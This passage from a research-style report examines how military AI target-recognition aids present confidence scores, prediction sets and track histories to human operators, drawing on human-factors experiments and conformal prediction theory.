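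| Average score shown | AI's actual accuracy | Suggestions adopted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 70% | 7.2 points |

People noticed the scores and acted on them, so inaccurate scores did harm. An error of ten points in either direction removed roughly two-fifths of the benefit of having the AI. Only about a quarter of the people with inaccurate scores realized that the scores were too high or too low. Before recalibration, all the detectors that Kuzucu and colleagues tested had errors larger than ten points.

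In a second experiment, with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback after each practice answer. About three-quarters of the participants shown inaccurate confidence scores now recognized the error. They followed the overconfident AI's wrong suggestions less often, but they also trusted its predictions less and rejected more of its correct suggestions. Their final accuracy did not significantly improve. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) likewise reports that feedback meant to calibrate trust did not help people use automated advice more accurately.

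A warning that scores run too high gives people a reason to doubt every suggestion but no way to tell which ones are wrong. Correcting the number before anyone sees it is probably better. In the earlier example of a launcher detector that moved to a new region, the display would show 31 percent instead of 0.92 with a caution beside it.

### Accurate scores that did not improve accuracy

Correct scores do not guarantee better decisions either. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose which of two unmanned vehicles to send on each of 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per choice. A decision aid recommended the better vehicle 75 percent of the time. For 67 of the students, each recommendation was labeled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident." The researchers told these students that the labels meant 90 and 60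 percent confidence, and the recommendations were right exactly that often.

The students who saw this information made about 85 correct choices per 100 missions, compared with about 84 for those who didn't. Sensitivity (d′) was 1.98 with the information and 1.99 without it. The students who had the information did use it, however.

| | "Somewhat confident" (60% right) | "Highly confident" (90% right) |
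|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Response bias, c | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Best c if both mistakes are equally bad | −0.22 | −1.22 |
| Best c if wrong acceptances are five times as bad | +0.64 | −0.33 |

The last two rows come from signal detection theory. If p is the share of recommendations that are right, and k is how many times worse it is to accept a wrong one than to reject a right one, the best bias is approximately

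c = ln[k(1 − p) / p] / d′.

If wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are counted as equally bad, the students were almost exactly as willing to accept the aid's recommendations as they should have been when it was "somewhat confident", and not willing enough when it was "highly confident". Correcting this would have gained them only perhaps two or three more correct choices per 100. If wrong acceptances were five times as bad as wrong rejections, as they might be in targeting, the same students would have been too willing to accept both kinds of recommendation.

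This display would pass the test for the categorical label, because the students could tell well-supported recommendations from weak ones and treated them differently. But the displayed confidence only changed how willing they were to accept recommendations. It did not make them better at telling right ones from wrong ones. With high-confidence recommendations, they also made correct choices faster (10.3 seconds compared with 12.0) and caught fewer errors. An operator who checks only recommendations with low scores will therefore miss the errors among those with high scores.

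Tatasciore and colleagues improved the students' sensitivity from 1.81 to 2.15 by showing how the aid had calculated its recommendation. The students also made correct choices about a second faster. But nearly all of the improvement in sensitivity came from accepting more right recommendations. The students rejected 73 percent of the wrong ones, compared with 72 percent when they saw less of the calculation. An equivalent display for a target recognition aid would be harder to design, because an object detector does not work through a short list of factors such as fuel and travel time.

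### What a low score should lead an operator to do

People can read a low confidence score as a sign that the label is wrong, when it may mean only that the label is less likely than usual to be right. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots an aid for handling in-flight icing, along with a graph of the aid's changing confidence. As Tatasciore and colleagues describe the results, these pilots were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability, but they commonly disagreed with all low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right.

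The unmanned-vehicle experiment shows how such a rule can lead to more wrong choices. In every 100 missions, 50 recommendations were "somewhat confident", and 30 of those were right. Rejecting all 50 would have produced 20 correct choices, and accepting all of them would have produced 30. The students looked at each one and made about 41 correct choices.

The rule is more defensible if wrong acceptances are five times as bad as wrong rejections. Rejecting all 50 recommendations then gives a weighted error score of 30, because 30 of them were right. The students wrongly accepted about five and wrongly rejected about four, which also gives a score of about 30. So an operator nominating targets might reasonably reject every detection with a low score, as long as somebody keeps looking at the vehicles this leaves out.

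The students outperformed the aid on its weaker recommendations because they were good at the task, making about 83 percent of their practice choices correctly without any aid. An operator looking at a distant object that fills only a few pixels may not be more accurate than the aid. If the aid is right 55 percent of the time on such images and operators are right 50 percent, operators will make more mistakes by relying on their own judgment than by following the aid, despite its low score.

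Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found this limit when people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Showing the AI's confidence helped people calibrate their trust but did not make the joint decisions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggested that better accuracy might also depend on whether people know something that would help them catch the AI's errors.

*Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) used the same income task but estimated how likely each person was to be right on each case. Each person first judged a small sample of cases. Software fitted a decision tree, a set of branching rules, to imitate those judgments, and the person corrected the rules. For each new case, the software applied the rules to similar cases with known answers and calculated how often the rules were right. This estimate could then be compared with the AI's own chance of being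 right.

Ma and colleagues tested three ways of using this comparison with 293 people. One displayed the AI's and the person's likelihoods of being right. The other two used the comparison without displaying it, to steer people towards the AI's answer or their own judgment, whichever was more likely to be right. All three led to more appropriate trust than showing only the AI's confidence, especially when the AI was wrong, and joint performance also improved.

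The method may not transfer easily to imagery, because people can write down rules about education and occupation but often can't say how they recognize a tank. A unit could instead test its operators on images with known answers and record their accuracy by range, terrain and sensor. Operators could then compare the aid's score with human accuracy. Unlike the score or an operator's own confidence, knowing that people get only half of the long-range images right gives the operator a reason to ask for a closer picture.

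### Formats and their cost under time pressure

An operator also has to find and understand the score before the decision is due. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) compared two ways of showing, on a simulated battlefield map, how certain an aid's identifications were. One printed the probabilities in a label next to each possible target. The other showed a dot that users had to hover over to see the probabilities.

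The labels gave users better situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what was happening on the map, and ensured that they read all the relevant probabilities. The paper acknowledges that its sample was small and that it tested only two designs. The simulation also paused at decision points so that researchers could assess what users knew, but operators don't get such pauses. At two seconds per dot, hovering over 30 targets would take the entire minute that the Patriot crew had to decide about the Tornado.

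DST Group, an Australian defense research agency, describes a target identification task in which people did worse when the display added written confidence to a symbol that already represented uncertainty. It suggests information overload as a possible reason. This result is compatible with the map study, because the label there gave users information they otherwise had to look for, while the text in this task repeated what the symbol already showed.

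More information about uncertainty may also fail to help. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students monitored a simulated ground robot. One group saw only the robot's current status, a second also saw its reasoning, and a third saw both plus its projected status and the uncertainty. The groups did not differ significantly in situation awareness. Since the projection and the uncertainty appeared together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

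Percentages are the most exact format and let an operator compare any two detections, but the operator has to read each number, and a crowded image may have dozens. Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which people judged, with help from an aid, whether blue or orange dots dominated an image. The aid expressed its certainty as a numerical rating, odds such as 39:1, or a percentage, and none of these formats improved how people used it.

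According to research cited by Gardony and colleagues, frequencies such as "3 out of 10" convey probabilities better than percentages do, particularly to people who are less comfortable with numbers. They therefore expected their row of ten dots to work better than a bar that filled up, but soldiers made about as many errors with the dots as with the bar. The soldiers took only 3.3 seconds on average to decide, and the estimate updated ten times a second, so they must have had little time to count dots. DST Group found that animated displays of uncertainty are generally less effective than static ones, which is consistent with this explanation. The dots were also less precise because of rounding, since an estimate of 75 percent filled eight of them.

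The scale may also have caused difficulty. An empty row meant "100% friendly" and a full one "100% enemy", so a half-filled row meant the estimate favored neither. On an ordinary confidence display, an empty row would mean no confidence. An operator who switched between the two displays could mistake strong evidence that a soldier was friendly for a lack of evidence about him.

**Verbal bands** are quick to read. Tatasciore and colleagues chose them to save mental effort, and cite earlier research in which people judged probabilities about equally well from words and numbers. They also cite experiments in which alarms with a middle level, such as "potentially too high", worked better than alarms with only "ok" and "too high". However, users may not know where one band ends and the next begins, and two nearly equal scores, such as 0.79 and 0.81, can receive different words. Operators therefore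 need to learn what each word means in numbers, as the students did.

**Color and opacity** let an operator scan many boxes without reading anything. But Gardony and colleagues cite a ranking of six visual cues by how intuitively they suggest uncertainty, and lightness of color came third and transparency last. They also warn that applying such cues to a detection box could make it harder to see. Operators would tend to overlook a faded box with a score of 0.55, so fading it would have much the same effect as raising the display threshold. Color is also a problem on a platform like Maven, where yellow and blue already indicate the kind of object in the box. Fuzziness ranked first, but soldiers disliked it in the soft-glow experiment.

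None of this evidence shows how many seconds each format takes to read. The experiment with the bar and dots might have provided figures, but a coding error delayed some of the targets, and the researchers left response times out of their analysis. For a decision that takes seconds, a fixed verbal band with known limits seems the safest choice, with the percentage one click away. An analyst with several minutes could use the percentage directly.

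### Evidence from cadets and aviators

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the evidence on how militaries interact with AI as limited. It reports a May 2025 experiment in which 236 US Army cadets at West Point had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They usually then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

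The advice came without a score. Instead, the cadets read either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or that its testing was still under way. This resembles the choice between a tested aid and one that displays "not tested here". The cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time after advice from a well-tested source and 4.6 percent after advice from a less-tested one. Whether the source was an AI or a person made no significant difference. The corresponding figures were 11.7 and 11.4 percent for 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or younger, who had taken the same test in 2022. (The paper's summary statistics give overall rates about twice as high for both groups, so the contrast between them is more dependable than the exact percentages.)

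Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. But the researchers randomized whether the advice was correct, so the source described as well tested was no more likely to be right than the other. Considering an adviser's test record is sensible, but the cadets had only a claim about testing, which they could not check. A label stating where an aid has been tested would probably influence officers like them even if it were false or outdated.

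The cadets may have changed their answers less often than the public because they were much better at the task, rather than because of their military education. They got 77 percent right in practice. The members of the public got 52 percent, barely better than guessing between two choices, so they had far less reason to stick with their first answer.

Experienced personnel may behave differently from cadets, especially when they are busy. USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, found that aviators complied with automation more as their workload increased, and that their answers to trust questionnaires were not enough to predict how they used it. The experiment did not involve target recognition, but if targeting officers respond the same way, they will be more inclined to accept a detection when they have less time to consider its score.

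## Single labels, ranked lists and prediction sets

A confidence score describes only the top-scoring class. Suppose an aid scores one vehicle 0.96 for "tank", 0.03 for "truck" and 0.01 for "launcher". It scores another 0.48 for "launcher", 0.40 for "truck" and 0.12 for "tank". A display that prints only the class label shows "tank" beside the first and "launcher" beside the second, without indicating that "launcher" only narrowly outscored "truck".

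Printing the score helps, but the operator still can't see how the model divided the other 0.52 among the other labels. Two detections that both read "launcher 0.48" can therefore need very different amounts of checking. If most of the remainder went to "tank", the vehicle is probably military either way and the doubt may hardly matter, but if most of it went to "truck", the vehicle may be civilian.

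A fixed list of classes causes a separate problem, as with the combine harvester. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) points out that when an object is unlike those the model was trained on, any single class misrepresents the uncertainty. It adds that some pictures fit several classes at once. A picture of a flatbed truck carrying a tank is an example.

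### What "tank" does not settle

An object detector learns to classify objects by type. Once the type is known, three more questions remain to be answered before an attack, and most of the evidence for answering them is outside the image.

| Question | Possible answer | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| What type of object is it? | A tank | The image |
| Whose is it? | The enemy's | Markings, location, radio signals, transponder replies |
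| Is it hostile? | Yes, it is firing | Its behavior and the rules of engagement |
| May someone lawfully attack it now? | No, the crew is surrendering | The situation at that moment |

Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks, so recognizing one doesn't establish whose it is. An enemy ambulance has legal protection, while a civilian truck can lose its protection if the enemy uses it to carry ammunition. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions limits military objectives to objects that make an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction or capture offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. Even then, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive.

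Suppose that 90 percent of the vehicles labelled "tank" are tanks, 70 percent of those tanks belong to the enemy, and 95 percent of those enemy tanks could lawfully be attacked. Then only about 60 percent of the labelled vehicles (0.90 × 0.70 × 0.95) are lawful targets. Even if the score is perfectly calibrated, an operator who reads "tank 0.90" as "target 0.90" has not considered whether the tank belongs to the enemy or whether attacking it would be lawful.

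The Vincennes crew's "F-14" tag combined type and identity in this way. Iran and the US Navy both flew F-14s, so the type alone did not make the aircraft Iranian. The crew inferred its nationality from the airfield and the transponder code, but the tag on the large screen stood for the whole conclusion. Patriot's symbol for an anti-radiation missile implied identity even more strongly, because a crew that sees such a missile coming straight at its radar is unlikely to ask whose it is.

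The US military's standard map symbols show type and identity separately. An icon gives the type, and the shape and color of the frame around it give the identity: blue for friendly, red for hostile, green for neutral and yellow for unknown. By that convention, Maven's yellow boxes would mean "identity unknown" rather than "potential target".

### "Unknown" as a label

Some aids can answer "unknown", but this may mean that the aid can't tell a launcher from a truck, that the object resembles nothing on the list, that nobody has examined the object yet, or that it failed to answer a transponder query. The operator's best responses to these are, in order, to get a closer picture, ask someone who might recognize the object, wait, and look for other evidence. If the display shows all four as "unknown", the operator can't tell which response fits.

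The simplest way to produce the label is to print "unknown" whenever the top score is below a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.6, the vehicle scored 0.48 for "launcher" is labeled "unknown". This avoids overstating the aid's confidence, but it discards the useful finding that the vehicle is probably a launcher or a truck. The cutoff also fails to catch a harvester that scores 0.96 for "tank".

Developers can instead add an "other vehicle" class and train it on harvesters, buses and tractors. This works for objects like those in the training images but may fail for a new kind of decoy. A separate measure of unfamiliarity, like the one Oksuz and colleagues built for whole images, does not need examples of every possible object. An aid could then show "launcher or truck" for an ambiguous picture and "not on the list" for an unfamiliar object.

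How a system handles an unknown object matters as much as the label "unknown". The Vincennes crew first entered the airliner as "unknown-assumed enemy", so by procedure a lack of evidence put it in a hostile category. A targeting platform could make the opposite choice and hide unknown objects. That would keep the harvester off the target board, but it would also hide any launcher the aid failed to recognize. Sending unknown objects to an analyst avoids both errors but takes time. If an aid marks 100 of 500 vehicles "unknown" and each takes a minute to check, the analyst needs 100 minutes.

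### Ranked lists of a fixed length

A ranked list would show the second vehicle as "launcher 0.48, truck 0.40, tank 0.12". It includes the second most likely class, which a single label leaves out, and adds little work for the operator when there is only one vehicle to consider.

Most ranked lists have a fixed length, usually called k. A top-3 list shows three classes even for the vehicle scored 0.96, although two of them have very low scores. Without the scores, both vehicles seem equally doubtful. Adding them gives the operator three numbers to read per vehicle, and a crowded image may contain 30 vehicles. A list that grows only when the image is ambiguous would avoid some of this clutter, but someone has to decide how likely a class must be to appear on it.

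### How conformal prediction decides which classes to keep

With conformal prediction, that decision depends on a target the designer chooses, such as "the list should contain the true class 90 percent of the time". The resulting list is a prediction set, and coverage is the share of sets that contain the true class. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe the usual four-step version in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*.

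1. Collect labelled images that the model did not train on, say 99 of them. These are the calibration images.
2. For each image, subtract from 1 the score the model gave to the true class. This is the nonconformity score, which is high when the model gave the truth little support. A truck that scored 0.40 for "truck" gets 0.60, whether or not "truck" came first.
3. Sort the nonconformity scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here n is the number of images, α is the error rate the designer accepts, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 images and a 90 percent target, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
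4. Suppose the 90th smallest is 0.85. For each new vehicle, keep every class whose nonconformity score is 0.85 or less, which means every class that scores at least 0.15.

The first vehicle gets the set {tank}, because no other class reaches 0.15. The second gets {launcher, truck}.

The 90 percent figure follows from how the scores rank. The new vehicle's true class also has a nonconformity score, although that score is unknown. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted. It therefore has a 90 in 100 chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the original scores, in which case the set contains the true class.

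This argument holds even if the model's confidence scores are poorly calibrated. If the scores are poor, the threshold lets in more classes, and a model that has learned nothing would list almost every class. But the argument does require exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 images is equally likely.

The 90 percent is also an average over many possible collections of calibration images. An aid calibrated on one collection of 99 images would usually have true coverage between 83 and 95 percent. With 1,000 images, the range narrows to about 88 to 92 percent. Coverage includes only the vehicles the detector has found, since a missed vehicle gets no box and no prediction set.

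### When rare vehicles fall outside the average

An aid can meet its 90 percent target and still fail on the vehicles that matter most. Suppose 95 percent of the objects are common vehicles and 5 percent are launchers. If the sets contain the true class for 92 percent of the common vehicles and only 52 percent of the launchers, the average is

0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.52 = 0.90.

The display could show "90 percent coverage" accurately even if nearly half of the launchers got sets without "launcher" in them. An operator who always picked the right class when it was in the set, and never looked beyond the set, would still misname those launchers. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates such an ideal person classifying photographs of plants and animals, where many species are rare. There, a method aimed at rare classes improved accuracy on the worst-served classes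 and lowered it only slightly on the best-served. Real operators might gain less, because they don't always recognize the right class when they see it.

One remedy is to calibrate each class separately, but this requires far more data than calibrating for average coverage. If launchers are 5 percent of 99 calibration images, there are about five of them, and step 3 requires the score at position ⌈6 × 0.9⌉ = 6 in a list of five. No such score exists, so the only way to guarantee 90 percent coverage for launchers is to put "launcher" in every set. The rule needs at least nine launcher images to give a threshold.

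Stricter limits on the error rate require many more test launchers. Even an aid that makes no mistakes must be tested on 299 launchers to show with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below 1 percent (0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05). *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) describes the same problem in medical imaging. Its method certified a 5 percent limit on severe errors for two of three kinds of image, but none of the three had enough severe cases to certify a 1 percent limit, even if the method had made no errors on them. Militaries may have fewer images of a rare enemy launcher than hospitals have of a rare disease.

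### Whether people label images better with sets

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024; not the Zhang and colleagues who studied income predictions) compared the formats directly. Each of 599 people labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 classes. One group had no aid, a second saw the model's top class with its score, and a third saw the top ten classes with their scores. A fourth saw a prediction set designed to include the correct class 95 percent of the time, sorted by the model's confidence but without scores.

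Average accuracy was 41 percent without a prediction and 63, 64 and 66 percent with the three prediction formats. Nearly all of the improvement came from having a prediction, and the choice of format changed accuracy by at most three points.

The formats differed more on particular kinds of image. Twelve of each person's 16 photographs had added blur, snow or frost, which made them unlike the model's calibration images. The table gives the estimated percentage of correct answers for some of the groups. "Easy" and "hard" refer to how well the model did.

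| Photographs | Average classes in set | Top class | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 56 | 65 | 74 |
| Degraded, easy | 17 | 90 | 86 | 80 |
| Degraded, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 17 | 36 | 45 |
| Degraded, hard, longer sets | 91 | 41 | 30 | 51 |

Prediction sets did best on the hard photographs and worst on the easy degraded ones. Every set for the easy images contained the right answer, but the model's first choice was always right for those images, so the sets only added wrong alternatives. On the hard photographs with the longest sets, people with no aid scored 52 percent, about the same as people with sets. The top-ten list contained the right class for only a fifth of those photographs, and people who saw it scored 30 percent, worse than people with no aid.

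These results come from only ten photographs per group (20 for the easy degraded ones), and the plausible ranges for the three formats overlap on the clear, hard photographs. Only the lists showed scores, so the formats differed in more than length. Few targeting aids would need a set of 91 classes. An aid that distinguishes 20 types of vehicle would produce much shorter sets, and people in this experiment did better with shorter sets on clear images.

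Cresswell and colleagues removed two of these differences. They gave each of 450 people one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph that appeared for 0.22 seconds, judging the emotion in an online comment, or sorting names into categories such as people and places. Each task had 10 or 20 classes. A third of the people had no aid, a third saw the model's top three classes, and a third saw conformal sets. The lists and sets had about the same coverage, and neither showed scores or the model's ranking.

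People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with top-3 lists on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the comments, they were correct 59.1 percent of the time, compared with 55.4 percent for people with top-3 lists. When the researchers used a less efficient method that raised the average set size from 2.49 classes to 2.77, accuracy on the comments fell to 56.9 percent. Sets made people significantly faster only at sorting names.

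The largest gains came when the set contained a single class. People did better in those cases because they knew that a label on its own meant the model's confidence was fairly high. A single label with a score, such as "Tank 0.96", might have worked just as well, but no group saw one. The experiment is good evidence that a list should vary in length, but little evidence on whether a set is better than a calibrated score.

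It also avoided the problem of rare classes by using common classes, with equal numbers of each. Even so, on several kinds of object the model recognized badly, such as batteries and bandages, people given prediction sets tended to do worse than people working alone. Participants also saw the correct answer after every trial, which operators seldom do.

### Opposite evidence, the same set

Hullman and colleagues argue that prediction sets have no agreed best use, because a set doesn't rank its members. With the threshold of 0.15, a vehicle scored 0.84 for "launcher" and 0.15 for "truck" gets the set {launcher, truck}. So does a vehicle with the scores reversed. Suppose accepting a wrong label is five times as bad as rejecting a right one, so accepting makes sense only when the label's probability is above 5/6, or about 0.83. An operator who sees calibrated scores would accept "launcher" for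 the first vehicle and reject it for the second, but one who sees only the sets has no reason to treat the two differently.

Single-class sets can hide differences as well. A vehicle scored 0.96 for "tank" gets the set {tank}, and so does one scored 0.72 for "tank" and 0.14 each for "truck" and "launcher". On this pair, a display that shows only the set would therefore fail the test applied to the categorical label, although it would pass on the pair at the start of the section. Listing the set's classes in order, with their calibrated scores, fixes both problems. The set then adds a reasoned cutoff to an ordinary ranked list.

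Without scores, people have to work out for themselves how to use the set. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants formed their own view first and then checked whether it was in the set, while others looked at the set before the picture. Hullman and colleagues describe several other approaches, such as treating every class in the set as equally likely, which would be badly wrong for the vehicle scored 0.84 and 0.15.

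Hullman and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Kiyani and others that a person who knows only the coverage, and wants to guard against bad outcomes, should choose the action whose worst result within the set is least bad. For {launcher, truck}, the worst result of attacking is destroying a civilian truck, and the worst result of taking another look is letting a launcher escape. Someone who considers destroying the truck worse should look again. For {tank}, though, the rule treats the vehicle as a tank and ignores the possibility that the set is wrong. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) addresses the same problem for a person who wants the lowest expected loss, and works out the decision rule and the sets together. Both rules require someone to specify how bad each mistake would be.

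The coverage figure is also easy to misread. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) says that a medical prediction set {B, D} at the 95 percent level means the disease is B or D "with 95% probability". Hullman and colleagues warn against this reading, because the percentage describes the method's average over many cases, not the case at hand. Suppose 60 of 100 vehicles get single-class sets, 95 percent of which are right, and 40 get longer sets, 82.5 percent of which contain the true class. The average coverage is 90 percent, which suggests a 10 percent risk of error, but an operator looking at a longer set faces a 17.5 percent risk.

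### Restricting operators to the set

Unlike single labels, prediction sets raise the question of whether the software should let the operator choose a class outside the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested this in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* with 2,751 people, who gave 194,407 answers about noisy photographs of 16 kinds of object, including trucks, cars and airplanes. The strict version of the system offered only the classes in the set, while the lenient version added an "Other" option that let people pick any other class. If a set was empty, both versions offered all 16 classes.

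People did better with the strict version, which limited them to answers in the prediction set, than with the lenient version at every setting worth using. On their own they were right 76 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for the model. In the lenient version, people found the right answer outside the set less often than they chose a wrong answer when the right one was inside. That comparison slightly overstates the benefit of restriction, because some of those wrong answers were also in the set and the strict version would have allowed them. The direct comparison of the two versions doesn't have this weakness.

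Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also searched for the coverage target that made people most accurate, instead of fixing it at 90 or 95 percent. Larger sets contain the correct label more often, but make it harder for people to pick out. The search assumes that a person who correctly chooses "truck" from {launcher, truck, tank} would also have chosen it from {launcher, truck}. One answer therefore provides information about several coverage targets, so the search needs far fewer trials. But it needs the correct answer after each trial, and it counts every mistake equally.

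Higher average accuracy can come with new mistakes. Suppose the prediction sets for 100 vehicles omit the true class in ten cases. An operator working alone would identify six of those ten correctly and 70 of the other 90, for a total of 76. If the operator must choose from the sets, all ten are wrong, but having fewer options raises the number correct among the other 90 to 83. Total accuracy rises by seven percentage points, even though the restriction causes six errors the operator would not have made alone.

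Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call this counterfactual harm in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. They developed a way to keep it below a chosen rate and found, using data from two human experiments, that limiting the harm lowers accuracy somewhat. A low rate may not be reassuring if the operator had recognized one of the six vehicles as an ambulance.

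The case for restriction is weaker in targeting than in the experiment. Every photograph in the experiment belonged to one of the 16 classes, so the right answer was always on the full list. A targeting model may have no class for a harvester, in which case no prediction set can contain the right answer. Operators may also have information that the model lacks, such as a report that a convoy of aid trucks is due on that road. Hullman and colleagues point out that probabilities based only on the model's information can mislead a person who has more.

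A targeting interface should therefore always offer "none of these" and "can't tell", even if people sometimes misuse them. Limiting the choices makes more sense for sorting a backlog of images where a mistake has no immediate consequence. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) extends the idea from labels to a series of actions, with a setting for how many actions the person may choose from. In targeting, such software would limit what operators can do as well as what they can call an object, so a missing option could do more harm.

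*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) proposes a compromise in which the person first names the plausible classes and the software combines them with the model's own. An operator might name "ambulance or truck" where the model has "launcher or truck". To guard against counterfactual harm, the method limits how often the combined set loses a correct class that the person had named. This approach uses the operator's knowledge, but it takes more time and doesn't help when the operator has no idea what the object is.

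### An opponent who changes the data

The 90 percent guarantee depends on new images resembling the calibration images, and an enemy has good reason to make them differ. Even if every vehicle looks the same as before, a change in how often each type appears can lower coverage. In the earlier example, the sets covered 92 percent of common vehicles and 52 percent of launchers. If the enemy brings in more launchers, so that they make up 30 percent of the vehicles instead of 5, average coverage falls to 80 percent (0.70 × 0.92 + 0.30 × 0.52).

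If camouflage netting lowers the "launcher" score of many launchers below 0.15, "launcher" drops out of their sets, but the interface still shows 90 percent because the threshold came from launchers without netting. Accidental damage to the image often gives some warning by making the sets larger. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the median set for a hard photograph grew from 15 classes to between 41 and 63 when they added blur, snow or frost. In the degraded photographs they sampled, the sets still contained the right class about 80 percent of the time or more.

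A deliberate deception would instead aim to produce a short set that is wrong. If the enemy covers a launcher so that it looks like a delivery truck, and the model scores it 0.96 for "truck", the operator sees only {truck}. The experiments suggest that people rely most on short sets like this one. A decoy launcher that the model labels {launcher} would mislead the operator in the same way. Zhang and colleagues left attacks of this kind to future work, but suggested that people might do worse when a set is less likely to contain the correct label.

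Cresswell and colleagues consider a person in the loop "perhaps the most robust defense to adversarial attacks", because the altered images used in such attacks don't, by definition, fool people. This is true of small pixel changes that confuse a neural network and leave a tank looking like a tank, but a good decoy can fool the person as well as the network. The defense also works only if the person can overrule the set. Under the strict version, an operator who sees a launcher in a picture labelled {truck} has to answer "truck".

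Hullman and colleagues summarize conformal methods for changing data. Some give more weight to the calibration images that best match the new conditions, which requires knowing how the conditions have changed. Others loosen the threshold after a set misses the true class and tighten it after a run of successes. This requires someone to find out what each vehicle really was, and by then the enemy may have changed the disguise again.

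A unit can still check part of the guarantee before it relies on the sets by photographing its own vehicles under netting, building decoys, and measuring coverage separately for each class and disguise. These tests won't reveal what the enemy will try next, so the display should also give the date of the last test.

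## Showing how a track's classification changed over time and across sensors

A prediction set describes a vehicle at one moment. Two vehicles can both have the set {launcher} even though the aid has labelled one "launcher" for five minutes and labelled the other "truck" until two seconds ago. A track's classification history records how its label and score changed and which sensor caused each change. An operator can miss this history when the software smooths labels between frames, when it combines several sensors into one label, or when the tracker confuses one object with another.

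### Label flicker and smoothing

A detector labels each frame separately, so a vehicle can go from "launcher" to "truck" and back within a second as it turns or drives through dust. Muthivhi, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference*, call this label flickering. It also occurs in drone video. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) tested programs that label every pixel instead of drawing boxes, and found that 16 to 29 percent of pixels changed label from one sampled frame to the next. The moving camera caused some of these changes, but correcting for its motion in one program lowered the average across five scenes only from 30 to 26 percent.

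Smoothing removes much of the flicker and usually makes the label more accurate. Muthivhi and colleagues linked detections of the same animal across four frames, taken a second apart, and combined the scores. On three collections of wildlife video, the best trackers raised accuracy from 45 to 51 percent, from 77 to 82, and from 22 to 24. A majority vote over the same frames gave smaller gains.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes a stronger kind of smoothing for software that reads traffic signs from a moving car. The software stores the last five labels and scores for each sign. Once a label is frequent enough and has a high enough average score, the software locks it, and only strong contradictory evidence can then change it. This raised accuracy by 10.6 percentage points over labelling each frame separately.

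Locking suits traffic signs because a sign doesn't turn into a different sign, so a contradictory reading is usually noise. A vehicle doesn't change type either, but a track can move from one vehicle to another. Suppose the software takes a reading every second and releases a lock after four contradictory readings in a row. If a track moves from a launcher to a truck, the display keeps showing "launcher" for three seconds after the first contradictory reading, without indicating that the latest readings disagree.

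A box can also stay on the screen when the detector has found nothing. In *Albireo* (2026), the software keeps drawing a confirmed object's box for a few frames after the detector misses it, at the position predicted from its past motion. This stops the box from blinking when a pole briefly hides a car. But an operator can't tell a predicted box from a detected one unless the display marks the difference.

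### Why ten frames may be worth only one

Combining frames affects the score as well as the label. Suppose launchers and trucks are equally common, and each of ten frames gives "launcher" a calibrated score of 0.6. One frame then favors "launcher" by odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. If the frames are independent, the odds multiply:

1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.7, and 57.7 / (57.7 + 1) ≈ 0.98.

The calculation requires conditional independence, meaning that for a given true class, an error in one frame does not change the chance of an error in the next. Frames a thirtieth of a second apart rarely meet this condition. A truck carrying a long pipe that looks like a missile tube will look like a launcher in all ten frames. If the frames are near-duplicates, the extra nine add almost no information and the probability stays close to 60 percent. If the ten contain as much information as three independent frames,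 it is about 77 percent.

The error grows with the frame rate. At 30 frames per second, one second of video of the same vehicle would give odds of about 190,000 to 1. The display would show 1.00, although the video contained little more information than a single ambiguous picture.

Muthivhi and colleagues multiply scores in this way and state that they assume independence. Their frames are a second apart, which makes the assumption more plausible. They use the result only to choose the most likely species, so it doesn't matter if the winning score is far too high. Their gains in accuracy are therefore good evidence for combining frames, but they don't show that the combined score is fit to display.

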